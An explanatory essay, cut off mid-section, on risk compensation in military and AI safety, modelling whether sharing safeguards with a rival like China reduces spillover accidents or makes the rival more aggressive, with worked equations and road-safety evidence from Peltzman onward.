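# Risk compensation in military safety technology and the question of sharing AI safeguards with a rival

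## What the question is and what the terms mean

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because a safety measure has lowered the risk they perceive. For example, brakes prevent crashes, but they also let people drive faster, since a driver who can stop within fifty metres can travel at speeds that would be too dangerous in a car that needed five hundred. Similarly, an armed force that acquires a device to prevent accidents may lose fewer people and machines, but it may also fly lower, shoot sooner and work its crews harder. It may do all of this and still have fewer accidents than before.

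The United States and China are competing to build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts that their governments agreed after a summit in Beijing to set up a dialogue on AI. Either could offer the other safety assistance, meaning safeguards (devices, software or procedures that prevent accidents or unauthorised action by a system) or the knowledge needed to build them. Each side has a selfish reason to want the other's forces safe, because a spillover accident, meaning an accident in a rival's forces that harms its neighbours, could start a war. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the image of "seatbelts and brakes" to express the opposing worry that a safer rival may also be a faster and bolder one.

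### Schumpeter's remark

The point about brakes dates back to at least 1942, when the economist Schumpeter used it in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* to defend big business. Critics condemned large firms for holding up prices, tying in customers and building spare capacity to keep competitors out. Schumpeter replied that long-range investment in a fast-changing industry is like shooting at a target that moves in jerks, and that few firms would attempt it without some protection. Most economists already accepted patents and insurance on these grounds, and he thought many of the condemned practices served the same purpose. Viewed at a single moment, the restrictions only hold down output, but over a longer period they protect its expansion. He saw no more paradox in this than in saying that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes".

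This is an analogy, not evidence about drivers or armies. Schumpeter treated the extra speed as the benefit and did not discuss accidents. He also wrote that the net effect of restrictive practices depends on the circumstances of each industry. His objection to judging from a snapshot still applies here. An engineer who tests a safeguard while everyone's behaviour is held fixed will count the accidents it prevents but miss whatever its users later do with the added safety.

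### The terms

Risk compensation is the theory that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions, as James Hedlund put it in a 2000 lecture reviewing research on injury prevention. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used location data from smart devices to compare behaviour before and after American states and counties ordered people to wear masks, treating the different dates of the orders as natural experiments. People under an order spent an average of 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went more often to some commercial places, especially restaurants, where the risk of infection was high. The data could not show whether transmission rose or fell on balance. A military case would be a fighter pilot who flies lower because the aircraft has the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS),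 which takes control at the last moment to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

People often confuse risk compensation with risk homeostasis, which is a stronger claim. Wilde proposed the name "risk homeostasis" in 1982 for a feedback loop in which, as *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* describes it, a person keeps risk near a comfortable target as a thermostat keeps a temperature. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* defines compensation as behaviour in which one action lowers the real probability of harm and induces another that raises it. The paper treats homeostasis as a mental mechanism that tracks perceived risk, which may have no connection with the real probability. If homeostasis held and people perceived risk accurately, safeguards would ultimately prevent no harm. Compensation can offset any share of a safeguard's benefit, and the paper's title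 calls it "at best partial" for masks.

That share is the offset. To measure it one needs a baseline, and Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety, gives the usual one: the fraction by which a change would reduce harm if road users went on behaving exactly as they did before. A redesigned guardrail might, on engineering grounds, promise 10% fewer deaths among drivers who hit it. The offset compares this promise with the outcome:

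$$\text{offset} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual reduction in accidents}}{\text{expected reduction in accidents}}$$

If drivers then take the bend faster, and deaths at the guardrail fall by 6% instead of 10%, the offset is 40%. If an army expects a rollover alarm to prevent 20 vehicle accidents a year, but it prevents only 15 because crews now drive across slopes they used to avoid, the offset is 25%. At 100% the safeguard yields no net gain, and above that accidents rise. In a much disputed 1975 study, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the offset for American car safety rules at about 100%.

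The operating envelope is the range of conditions (speed, height, load, weather, closeness to others) in which a system can work or in which its owners allow it to work. Headlights extend a car's envelope to include night driving. An aircraft carrier's envelope includes the weather in which it can launch and land aircraft. Rules usually keep operators some way inside the physical limits. Cook (1998) argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that safety improves when operators can accurately judge whether their actions are moving the system towards "the edge of the envelope" or away from it.

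Tempo is the rate at which a force completes its cycle of detecting, deciding and acting. A National Academies workshop report describes the arrival of satellite broadcast in the first Gulf War. When forces depended on telephones, whoever found a target also had to shoot it, because there was no other way to coordinate the attack. With broadcast, anyone who saw a target could announce it, and any listener in the area could fire. Tempo is one part of aggressiveness, which here means how fast and how close to its limits a force chooses to operate.

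A combat multiplier makes a force more effective at fighting without adding troops or weapons. The same equipment can also be a safeguard. Night-vision goggles, for example, let existing helicopter crews fight after dark, and they make those crews less likely to fly into a hillside because they can see it.

### Operators, organisations and designers

Operators, commanders and designers can all respond to a new safeguard. The operator can move closer to the permitted edge of the envelope. The organisation, through its commanders, can shift that edge outwards by changing the rules, the tasks or the schedule. Designers can shift the physical edge by building a system that nobody could use without the safeguard.

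Psychologists who write about risk compensation are concerned with the operator, whose response to a safeguard need not be a deliberate trade-off. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had volunteers wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and told them the headgear was only there to hold the device. The helmet group scored significantly higher on laboratory measures of risk taking and sensation seeking, although the tasks involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. The experimenters' explanation is that the helmet unconsciously brings ideas of safety to mind. If so, a safeguard could make people bolder even about risks it does not protect them from, which is more surprising than drivers going faster because they have good brakes. However, this is a single laboratory experiment, conducted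 in conditions very different from those in a cockpit.

An organisation responds through orders and timetables. David Woods, who studies how complex systems cope with disruption, says in a podcast interview recorded in 2025, Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, that leaders who receive a new capability use it to get more done, and rarely to lighten the workload or create a buffer. He calls this pattern the "law of stretched systems". If a safeguard halves the accident rate of a low-flying exercise, a commander who follows this pattern lowers the minimum height or schedules the exercise at night, and the pilots comply whether or not they feel any safer.

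This pressure exists before any safeguard arrives. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's finding that systems tend to migrate towards states of higher risk, and that defences are likely to degenerate when the pressure to save costs dominates. Rasmussen thought this migration was predictable and therefore manageable. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that the well-known studies of safe aircraft carriers took place in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without major consequences. In wartime, the speed of operations competes with safety, and the safety of the crew, the aircraft and even the ship may no longer come first. They found no statistics comparing carrier accident rates in peace and war, so the size of the difference is unknown.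 Still, their argument is a reason to be cautious about peacetime cases in which a force received a safeguard and seemed to change nothing, because the force may have had little reason yet to take more risks.

The designer's response is the hardest to observe, because no earlier version of the system exists for comparison. Someone designing a car to go 200 kilometres an hour, for example, assumes from the start that it will have brakes. A military example is runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches an untrusted controller and switches to a trusted one before the system breaks a safety limit. With such a monitor, an engineer can put a machine-learned controller into an aircraft that no authority would clear to fly on that controller alone. The force then has an aircraft it could not otherwise have used, even though the pilot has not become bolder and the squadron's rules may be the same.

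Only the operator's response is risk compensation in the psychological sense. The distinction makes little difference to an opponent, since a squadron that arrives lower and sooner is just as dangerous whether its pilots felt invulnerable or were following orders from headquarters. But it matters a good deal when interpreting the evidence. Motorists choose their own speed, so a study of motorists captures most of the response to a safeguard. Soldiers choose far less for themselves, and a finding that individual pilots barely react to a safeguard would not show how their commanders and suppliers responded.

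### Neighbouring effects

Complacency is a loss of attention without choosing to take more risk. A driver with a lane-keeping system who looks out of the side window is complacent, and so is a sentry who stops scanning the perimeter because the alarm has always worked. Both become less safe without getting anything done faster. Complacency in a rival's forces would cause more accidents, including spillover accidents, without adding to the rival's strength in combat, whereas compensation trades safety for speed or reach.

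In organisations the two overlap, because what starts as inattention can become a new and riskier standard practice. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises a theory of how disasters incubate, in which a good safety record breeds complacency, people come to treat deviations as normal, and the organisation drifts towards the boundary of acceptable behaviour. The paper adds that such an organisation is badly prepared when a special mission suddenly ties its parts more closely together.

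*Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, uses "disinhibition" only for a loss of self-restraint, as when a drunk person no longer cares about the danger. Someone who compensates for risk still cares about the danger but accepts it in exchange for a benefit.

A safeguard can also provide less benefit than expected because the device itself causes harm. Dulac and her co-authors describe the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown of the core. Anyone who calculated an offset from accident totals alone would attribute this loss to riskier behaviour, even though nobody there had become bolder, and would make the same mistake with losses caused by complacency. A researcher has to observe behaviour as well as accidents to attribute an offset to compensation.

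Finally, some safeguards improve performance directly. A useful test is whether adding the safeguard makes the system do its job better when the operators' behaviour, the organisation's rules and the rest of the design stay the same. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system to produce answers that people rate highly, passes this test. RAND classes it as directly dual-use, because the same training can instil whatever values the trainer prefers. Better brakes fail the test, because a car fitted with them arrives no earlier if the driver behaves as before.

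### Why a combat multiplier does not need a 100% offset

Much of the civilian debate has been about whether riskier behaviour cancels the whole benefit of a safety measure. That threshold makes sense for road safety, where the measure exists to save lives, but it is the wrong one for a military opponent. In an invented example, an air force flies 10,000 sorties a year and loses 10 aircraft to accidents. A new safeguard would halve the losses if nothing else changed, but commanders respond by ordering 12,000 sorties and lowering the minimum height. The accident rate falls from 1.0 to 0.6 per thousand sorties, instead of the 0.5 that the engineers promised.

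| | Before | Safeguard, behaviour unchanged | Safeguard, behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorties a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Accidents per 1,000 sorties | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Aircraft lost to accidents a year | 10 | 5 | 7.2 |

The air force loses 28% fewer aircraft than before, so the safeguard has worked. Its opponent now faces 20% more sorties, flown at lower altitude. The offset is 44% when measured by aircraft lost but only 20% when measured by accidents per sortie, because the per-sortie rate leaves out the extra flying. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous the air force has become to its enemy, which depends on the combat value of the extra sorties and lower altitude. Accident statistics do not record that value.

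ISHN's workplace safety column *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* says that American football players take more risks in helmets and pads but still suffer far fewer injuries than they would without them. The column gives no figures, but the example illustrates how protective gear can make the wearer safer overall while making the game rougher for opponents.

Conversely, pilots who used a safeguard only to show off near the ground could raise the offset to 100% without adding to their side's fighting power. A force that didn't change how it flew would have an offset of zero, but it would still end the year with five more aircraft than it would have had without the safeguard. For a state deciding whether to help a rival, the number of accidents and the strength of the rival's forces are therefore separate quantities, and a safeguard can reduce accidents while making the rival stronger.

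## Models of how added safety turns into added aggressiveness

How aggressively a force operates once it has a safeguard affects both its accident record and the danger it poses to an enemy. Traffic researchers, economists and political scientists have modelled that choice. Their models cannot predict what a particular army or air force will do, but they show which circumstances make the response to a safeguard large or small, and when a rival could become bolder even as its accident record improves.

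### Wilde's target and Evans's parameter

In Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, drivers keep comparing the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and they change their speed, following distance or attention until the two match. If engineers straighten a dangerous bend, drivers perceive less risk and speed up until it returns to the level they accept. This level, which Wilde called the target, depends on what people expect to gain and lose from risky and from cautious behaviour. A courier paid per delivery has a higher target than someone out for a Sunday drive. Wilde therefore hoped to reduce accidents by lowering the target, for example by rewarding people for accident-free years. On this theory, an air force willing to lose ten aircraft a year would keep losing about ten however good its equipment became, because it would use each new safety device to fly more aggressively.

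Leonard Evans, a physicist who studied traffic safety at General Motors, wrote the relationship in a form that leaves the size of the response open:

$$\text{actual change} = (1+f)\times\text{expected change}$$

The expected change is the engineer's forecast. The parameter $f$ measures the feedback from users and equals the offset with its sign reversed. If $f=0$, users do not respond. If $f=-1$, their response cancels the whole benefit, and if $f$ is below $-1$, a measure meant to prevent accidents causes more of them. For the redesigned guardrail, with its offset of 40%, $f$ is $-0.4$. If a measure makes people more careful, $f$ is positive and the measure prevents more accidents than its designers predicted.

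Homeostasis is the claim that $f$ always settles at $-1$, whereas Evans treated $f$ as a quantity to measure separately for each safety measure. His equation describes how users respond but not why, so it is little help in predicting the response to a safeguard that nobody has fielded yet. Such a prediction requires some account of what users gain by taking the extra risk.

### One force choosing how hard to push

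Suppose a commander sets a force's aggressiveness, $a$, by deciding how low it flies, how fast it drives or how many sorties it attempts. Let the probability of an accident be

$$p=(1-s)\,k\,a^{n}$$

Here $k$ is a constant for how dangerous the activity is, and $n$ describes how steeply the danger rises with aggressiveness. With $n=2$, doubling aggressiveness quadruples the probability of an accident. At any given level of aggressiveness, the safeguard prevents a share $s$ of accidents, so $s=0.5$ means it halves them.

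Pushing harder also brings military benefits, but usually less with each step, because a squadron attacks the most valuable targets first. Let one more unit of aggressiveness be worth $b\,a^{-m}$, where $b$ is a constant. If $m=0$, every step is worth as much as the one before, and the larger $m$ is, the faster the gain fades. Finally, let each accident cost the force a fixed amount $L$. The commander does best by pushing harder until the next step would lose as much through accidents as it gains:

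$$b\,a^{-m}=L\,(1-s)\,k\,n\,a^{n-1}$$

Collecting the powers of $a$ on one side gives the chosen level of aggressiveness:

$$a^{\,n-1+m}=\frac{b}{L\,k\,n\,(1-s)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\propto(1-s)^{-1/(n-1+m)}$$

Putting this back into the formula for accidents gives

$$p\propto(1-s)\cdot(1-s)^{-n/(n-1+m)}=(1-s)^{(m-1)/(n-1+m)}$$

As long as $n-1+m$ is positive, a better safeguard always makes the force more aggressive. Accidents can go either way. They rise if $m$ is below 1, stay level if it is exactly 1, and fall if it is above 1. The steepness $n$ affects the size of the change but not its direction. For a safeguard that would halve accidents if behaviour stayed the same, with $n=2$, the results are:

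| $m$ | Aggressiveness | Accident probability | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2 | × 2 | 300% |
| 1 | × 1.41 | unchanged | 100% |
| 3 | × 1.19 | × 0.71 | 41% |

These illustrative figures come from the formula, not from data on any armed force. The last row is awkward for an opponent, because the force has 29% fewer accidents but operates 19% more aggressively than before.

In the middle row, accidents return to their old level, as they would under homeostasis, even though this commander has no target level of risk and is only weighing gains against losses. Finding an offset of 100% therefore would not show that Wilde was right about the psychology.

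When $m$ is 1 or less, the total benefit grows without limit as the force gets bolder, but when $m$ is above 1 it approaches a ceiling. So in this model a safeguard reduces accidents only if the force's gain from being bolder is limited.

The offset is a poor measure of added aggressiveness because, when danger climbs steeply, a small increase in speed cancels much of the added safety. With $n=4$ and $m$ still at 3, aggressiveness rises by only 12% and accidents fall by 21%. The offset is now 59% instead of 41%, although aggressiveness rises less than it did with $n=2$.

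The model also assumes that the commander knows how good the safeguard is. Overconfidence can cancel the safeguard's benefit. If the device halves accidents but the commander believes it prevents three quarters of them, then with $n=2$ and $m=3$ aggressiveness rises by 41%, instead of the 19% expected with an accurate estimate, and accidents return to their original level.

The most important assumption is that the safeguard cuts risk by the same proportion at every level of aggressiveness. The commander's choice depends on how much risk the next step adds, not on the total risk. A fire-suppression system in a hangar saves the same number of parked aircraft however low the squadron flies, so it gives no reason to fly lower. In the formula, a safeguard of this kind subtracts a fixed amount from $p$ and leaves $a$ unchanged. A ground-collision system does give a reason to fly lower, because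 it prevents more accidents the lower the squadron flies.

### Restraint and ceilings

*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a more pessimistic result with a single AI laboratory. Outsiders do an amount $S$ of safety work, and the laboratory then chooses how capable a system to deploy, $C$. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe, and the probability that it is safe is $e^{-C/S}$. If all goes well, the laboratory's utility is $C+k$, where $k$ is how much better it considers life without AI than the catastrophe. Its expected utility is therefore

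$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+k)$$

which is greatest at $C=S-k$, or at zero if $S$ is smaller than $k$.

If $k=0$, the probability of survival is $e^{-1}$, about 37%, however much safety work anyone does, because the laboratory converts every improvement into capability. If $k$ is positive, the more typical case according to the essay, safety work makes matters worse. With $k=1$, the laboratory deploys nothing while $S$ is 1 or less, and survival is certain. At $S=2$ it deploys a system with $C=1$, and survival falls to 61%. At $S=4$ it chooses $C=3$, and survival is 47%. Someone with a lot to lose stays away from a very dangerous technology, but starts using it once safety work makes it less dangerous. The essay's example is that if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes.

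In aviation, however, further safety work eventually made each flight far safer. The essay explains this by a ceiling on how much anyone can gain from flying recklessly. If $C$ in the example above cannot exceed 3, the results change after $S=4$. At $S=8$ the laboratory still chooses $C=3$, and survival recovers to 69%. Survival therefore falls at first as safety work increases, then rises again. The same consideration put the dividing line at $m=1$ in the commander's case. However, the commander loses a fixed amount in an accident, while the laboratory loses everything it would have gained.

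The essay concludes that compensation is likely to be strong where fear of accidents keeps people far below the level they would otherwise choose. It offers the guess that AI developers were not yet in that position, and a commenter on the forum agreed that they were close to "full steam ahead". This may be changing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of the AI company Anthropic argued for slowing AI capabilities development, and that other leaders of American AI firms voiced support. A developer that really is holding back for safety reasons has more room to speed up when it receives a better safeguard.

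*Notes on risk compensation* speculates that if people in the richer country have more to lose, work that makes American AI systems safer would induce more compensation than the same work on Chinese ones. The essay adds that the comparison reverses if the relevant decision-makers in China consider life without AI better than their American counterparts do. Its more practical advice is to improve the safety of the medium-capability system that a developer was going to deploy anyway, without making it equally safe to deploy the more powerful system that the developer was holding back out of fear. As with the hangar and the low-flying squadron, the effect depends on whether the safeguard makes the next step less dangerous.

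### Why a rival enlarges the offset

A patrol boat that can already catch every smuggler gains little from another five knots. Against an enemy patrol boat, though, the same five knots may decide who wins, however fast both boats already are. Competition can therefore keep pushing harder valuable when the benefit would otherwise have faded.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model of this situation that Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed for competition in AI. In the model, each level of safety limits the performance a company can achieve. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, provided no disaster happens first. A safety breakthrough shifts this tradeoff, so that a system of the same performance is safer. Companies then give up some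 of the added safety for performance in order to beat their rivals. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that competition can erase the benefit of the breakthrough. It adds that compensation is also worse when harm falls on outsiders and when there is no regulation.

Companies at the performance boundary, where further gains are impossible or too expensive, keep the added safety because they have no worthwhile performance gains to trade it for. Safety research may therefore do the most good when developers are reckless, since reckless developers are already at the boundary. If developers are somewhat careful and operate well below it, small improvements may only encourage them to take more risk, and total safety rises only once the improvements are large enough to bring them to the boundary. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model leaves out the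 possibility that safer technology encourages research that moves the boundary outwards. Some compensation would then occur even at the boundary, though probably less.

In some versions of the model, a safety improvement raises total risk above its original level. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule would have to determine the winner. A military opponent has less reason than a safety researcher to find this reassuring, since performance can rise even when total risk does not.

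An invented contest shows how much difference a rival can make. Two evenly matched forces each have a chance of winning equal to their share of the total aggressiveness, so a force with 60% of the total wins 60% of the time. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the same kind of rule, with performance in place of aggressiveness, to decide who wins a race for AI. Keep $n=2$ and a safeguard that would halve accidents, and let each force care only about winning and about its own accidents:

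| Who has the safeguard | Recipient's aggressiveness | Recipient's accidents | Recipient's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Both | 1.41 | 1 | 50% |
| Only one force | 1.39 | 0.97 | 59% |

When both forces get the safeguard, both push harder, neither gains an advantage and accidents return to their old level. When only one gets it, that force becomes 39% more aggressive and wins more often, but its accidents fall by just 3%. The offset in this case is about 94%, compared with 41% for the lone commander with $m=3$. It is larger because, in a contest between evenly matched opponents, the gain from pushing harder fades only as fast as it does with $m=1$.

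General resources need separate treatment because the recipient can spend them on safety or performance. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, competitors divide their computing power between the two, and safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. For identical competitors whose safety and performance each grow with the square root of computing power, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if each 1% gain in performance reduces safety by more than 1%. Subsidizing computing for only one competitor can also increase the risk, unless the subsidy is so large that nobody else can keep up, which leaves the winner free to be careful.

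*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly models firms that divide resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, depending on the number of firms. A donor should therefore not expect computing power or money to have the same effect as a specific safeguard.

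### Races between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by $e$, which the draft calls enmity. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

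In one of the draft's numerical examples, enmity is 0.3, one state leads at level 2 and the other lags at level 1. If each attempt to deploy the most powerful version carries a disaster risk of more than about 20%, both states wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys a weaker version, and both would deploy fully if tied. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Each time the risk per attempt falls below one of these thresholds, the overall probability of disaster jumps, because the states start taking a gamble they had previously refused. Once they deploy fully at every stage, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk.

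Greater enmity can make the race more dangerous here and never makes it safer. But it also makes a safety improvement more likely to help, because bitter rivals may already be deploying the most powerful systems they have. A moderately hostile and moderately careful state has the most restraint to give up, which fits the result at the performance boundary. One therefore cannot infer a large offset from hostility alone, and would need to know whether the rival is deploying less powerful systems than it could.

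The draft finds the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, which is closer to most military accidents. It also finds that a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy may cut corners that it would not cut if it caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar question with human participants. Pairs competed under fixed rules and chose between safe and unsafe development, while the experimenters varied how much players themselves stood to lose by taking risks. The result in the title suggests that a player's position in the race was the main influence. If states behave in the same way, a safeguard may change a laggard's conduct less by reducing what it stands to lose from risks than by helping it catch up or leaving it behind. However, participants in an idealised game are a poor substitute for a general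 staff, so states may well behave differently.

Newer models let competitors adjust their speed continuously. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can race, pause or go at any speed in between, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed rate $g$, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. No disaster can occur while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Above it, they face a hazard that would end both firms' profits for good. Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

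- If $\lambda<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and lasting mutual restraint at the threshold is not.
- If $\lambda$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- If $\lambda>(1-g)\alpha$, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

If $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 1.2, the firms can hold each other to the safe pace. A safeguard that cuts the hazard to 0.4 removes that possibility, and the firms race. The hazard is lower, but they now face it continually, whereas at the safe pace they faced none. Faster safety progress has the opposite effect. If $g$ rises to 0.7 while the hazard stays at 0.4, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and restraint becomes possible again. Helping a rival speed up safety research therefore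 has a different effect from making it less dangerous to run ahead of that research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. However, their mechanism depends on a disaster that ruins both sides, so it fits the loss of control of an advanced AI system much better than the crash of a fighter aircraft.

The strength of competitive pressure depends heavily on the assumed numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in the period between the automation of machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. The probability of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 4% under the common rule. If every laboratory had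 to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of the baseline 5%, the probability would still be 54%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and a different scenario would give different results. But the comparison illustrates why more safety effort may do little to slow a race, since each laboratory still wants to arrive first.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms rush to deploy when being first brings an advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost to themselves. An army that can watch its opponent test a new weapon has the same reason to wait.

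### The donor's test

A state considering whether to give a rival a safeguard has to compare fewer spillover accidents with a more aggressive opponent. Let $E$ be the donor's loss if a spillover accident happens, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities of such an accident without and with the assistance. Let $H$ be the donor's expected wartime loss for each unit of rival aggressiveness, with the chance of war already counted in, and let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the rival's aggressiveness before and after. On these terms, assistance pays if

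$$E\,(p_0-p_1)>H\,(a_1-a_0)$$

Suppose there is a 2% chance over the next decade that an accident in the rival's forces will spill over, and that the donor would lose 100 if it did. Suppose also that the rival's present aggressiveness is 1 and that spillover accidents are a fixed share of all its accidents. With $n=2$, $s=0.5$ and $m=3$, the probability falls from 2% to 1.41% and aggressiveness rises from 1 to 1.19. The left side is then $100\times0.0059$, or 0.59, and the right side is $0.19H$. The two are equal when $H$ is about 3.1, so the donor should help only if $H$ is below that.

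Because $H$ already includes the chance of war, it may be easier to consider how much the added aggressiveness would harm the donor if a war occurred. If the chance of war over the decade is 5%, assistance leaves the donor better off as long as the rival's additional 19% of aggressiveness would do the donor less than about 12 units of harm in that war, on the scale where a spillover accident does 100.

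All the numbers here are invented for illustration. The break-even value rises in direct proportion to $E$ and $p_0$, so a donor who fears an accidental nuclear war can tolerate a much more aggressive rival than one who fears a stray drone. The result is more sensitive to $m$, which nobody can infer from a rival's budget or accident reports. At $m=5$ the break-even $H$ is about 6. At $m=1$ it is zero, because accidents do not fall while the rival still becomes more aggressive. At $m=0$ both accidents and the rival's aggression leave the donor worse off.

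Competition makes the test harder to pass. In the contest where only one force received the safeguard, its accidents fell by 3% and its aggressiveness rose by 39%. With the same 2% and the same loss of 100, the break-even $H$ is about 0.15, roughly a twentieth of the figure for a commander whose gains fade quickly. But if a rival is already at its performance boundary, the safeguard halves its accidents without changing its aggressiveness, so on this test the donor should help whatever the value of $H$.

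The inequality leaves out the aircraft and crews that the safeguard saves for the rival, as well as any direct improvement in performance. Both would add terms to the right-hand side, so the simple version makes the case for assistance look somewhat stronger than it is. It also assumes that the assistance is given without conditions.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, instead study a bargain in which a technological leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. They find that such a bargain can sometimes be self-enforcing. In the terms of the donor's test, the condition is meant to keep $a_1$ close to $a_0$ while the donor still gets the reduction in accidents. The donor would have to be able to see whether the rival was complying. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer a competitor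 can hide its progress, because the competitor can build a larger lead before the other side finds out and responds.

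## Evidence from road traffic and motor racing

The donor's test depends on how much a rival's behaviour changes, and nobody has measured that change for an army. Economists and traffic researchers have measured it for motorists, taxi drivers and racing drivers. Their estimates of the offset range from about zero to 100%, partly because people respond differently to different devices and partly because most of the studies had to infer risky driving from crash statistics.

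### Peltzman and his critics

In the mid to late 1960s the American government required carmakers to fit seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman tested that claim against the national record in *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975). According to Vrolix's research review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006), he took American accident data for 1947 to 1972 and used the years before the rules to project what the death rate would have been without them, allowing for alcohol, youth, speed, income, the cost of an accident and a time trend.

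The actual death rate was no lower than the projection, so Peltzman concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete". The figures over time suggested that some car occupants had survived but more pedestrians had died as a result, and that non-fatal accidents had become more common. He argued that protection makes "driving intensity" (speed, thrills, inattention) less dangerous for motorists, so they choose more of it. The theory does not predict how much more, so the figure of 100% rests entirely on the data. In a longer monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, he described the evidence more mildly, as consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

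The main weakness is that Peltzman did not observe anyone driving. He calculated the offset by comparing a forecast with the death count, so any error in the forecast looks like a change in behaviour. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment, it should have cut them by about 17%. A forecast that was 17% too low would make the equipment appear to have had no effect, even if it had worked fully as expected.

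Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and cited other studies in which belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and allowed for car weight, the share of truck traffic and the types of road used. They found signs of extra pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the original model with richer data and found little or no offset. All three studies still used national totals, so they share some of Peltzman's problem. But his result mostly disappeared when other researchers improved the data, so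 it is a poor basis for expecting a full offset elsewhere.

### Seat-belt laws

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that have just changed their law with states that haven't. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used annual data from every US jurisdiction for 1983 to 1997, including the share of people who wore belts. They also allowed for the possibility that people buckle up because their roads have become more dangerous. To test for compensation, they looked at deaths of pedestrians and cyclists, whom seat belts don't protect. If belted drivers become careless, these deaths should rise with belt use.

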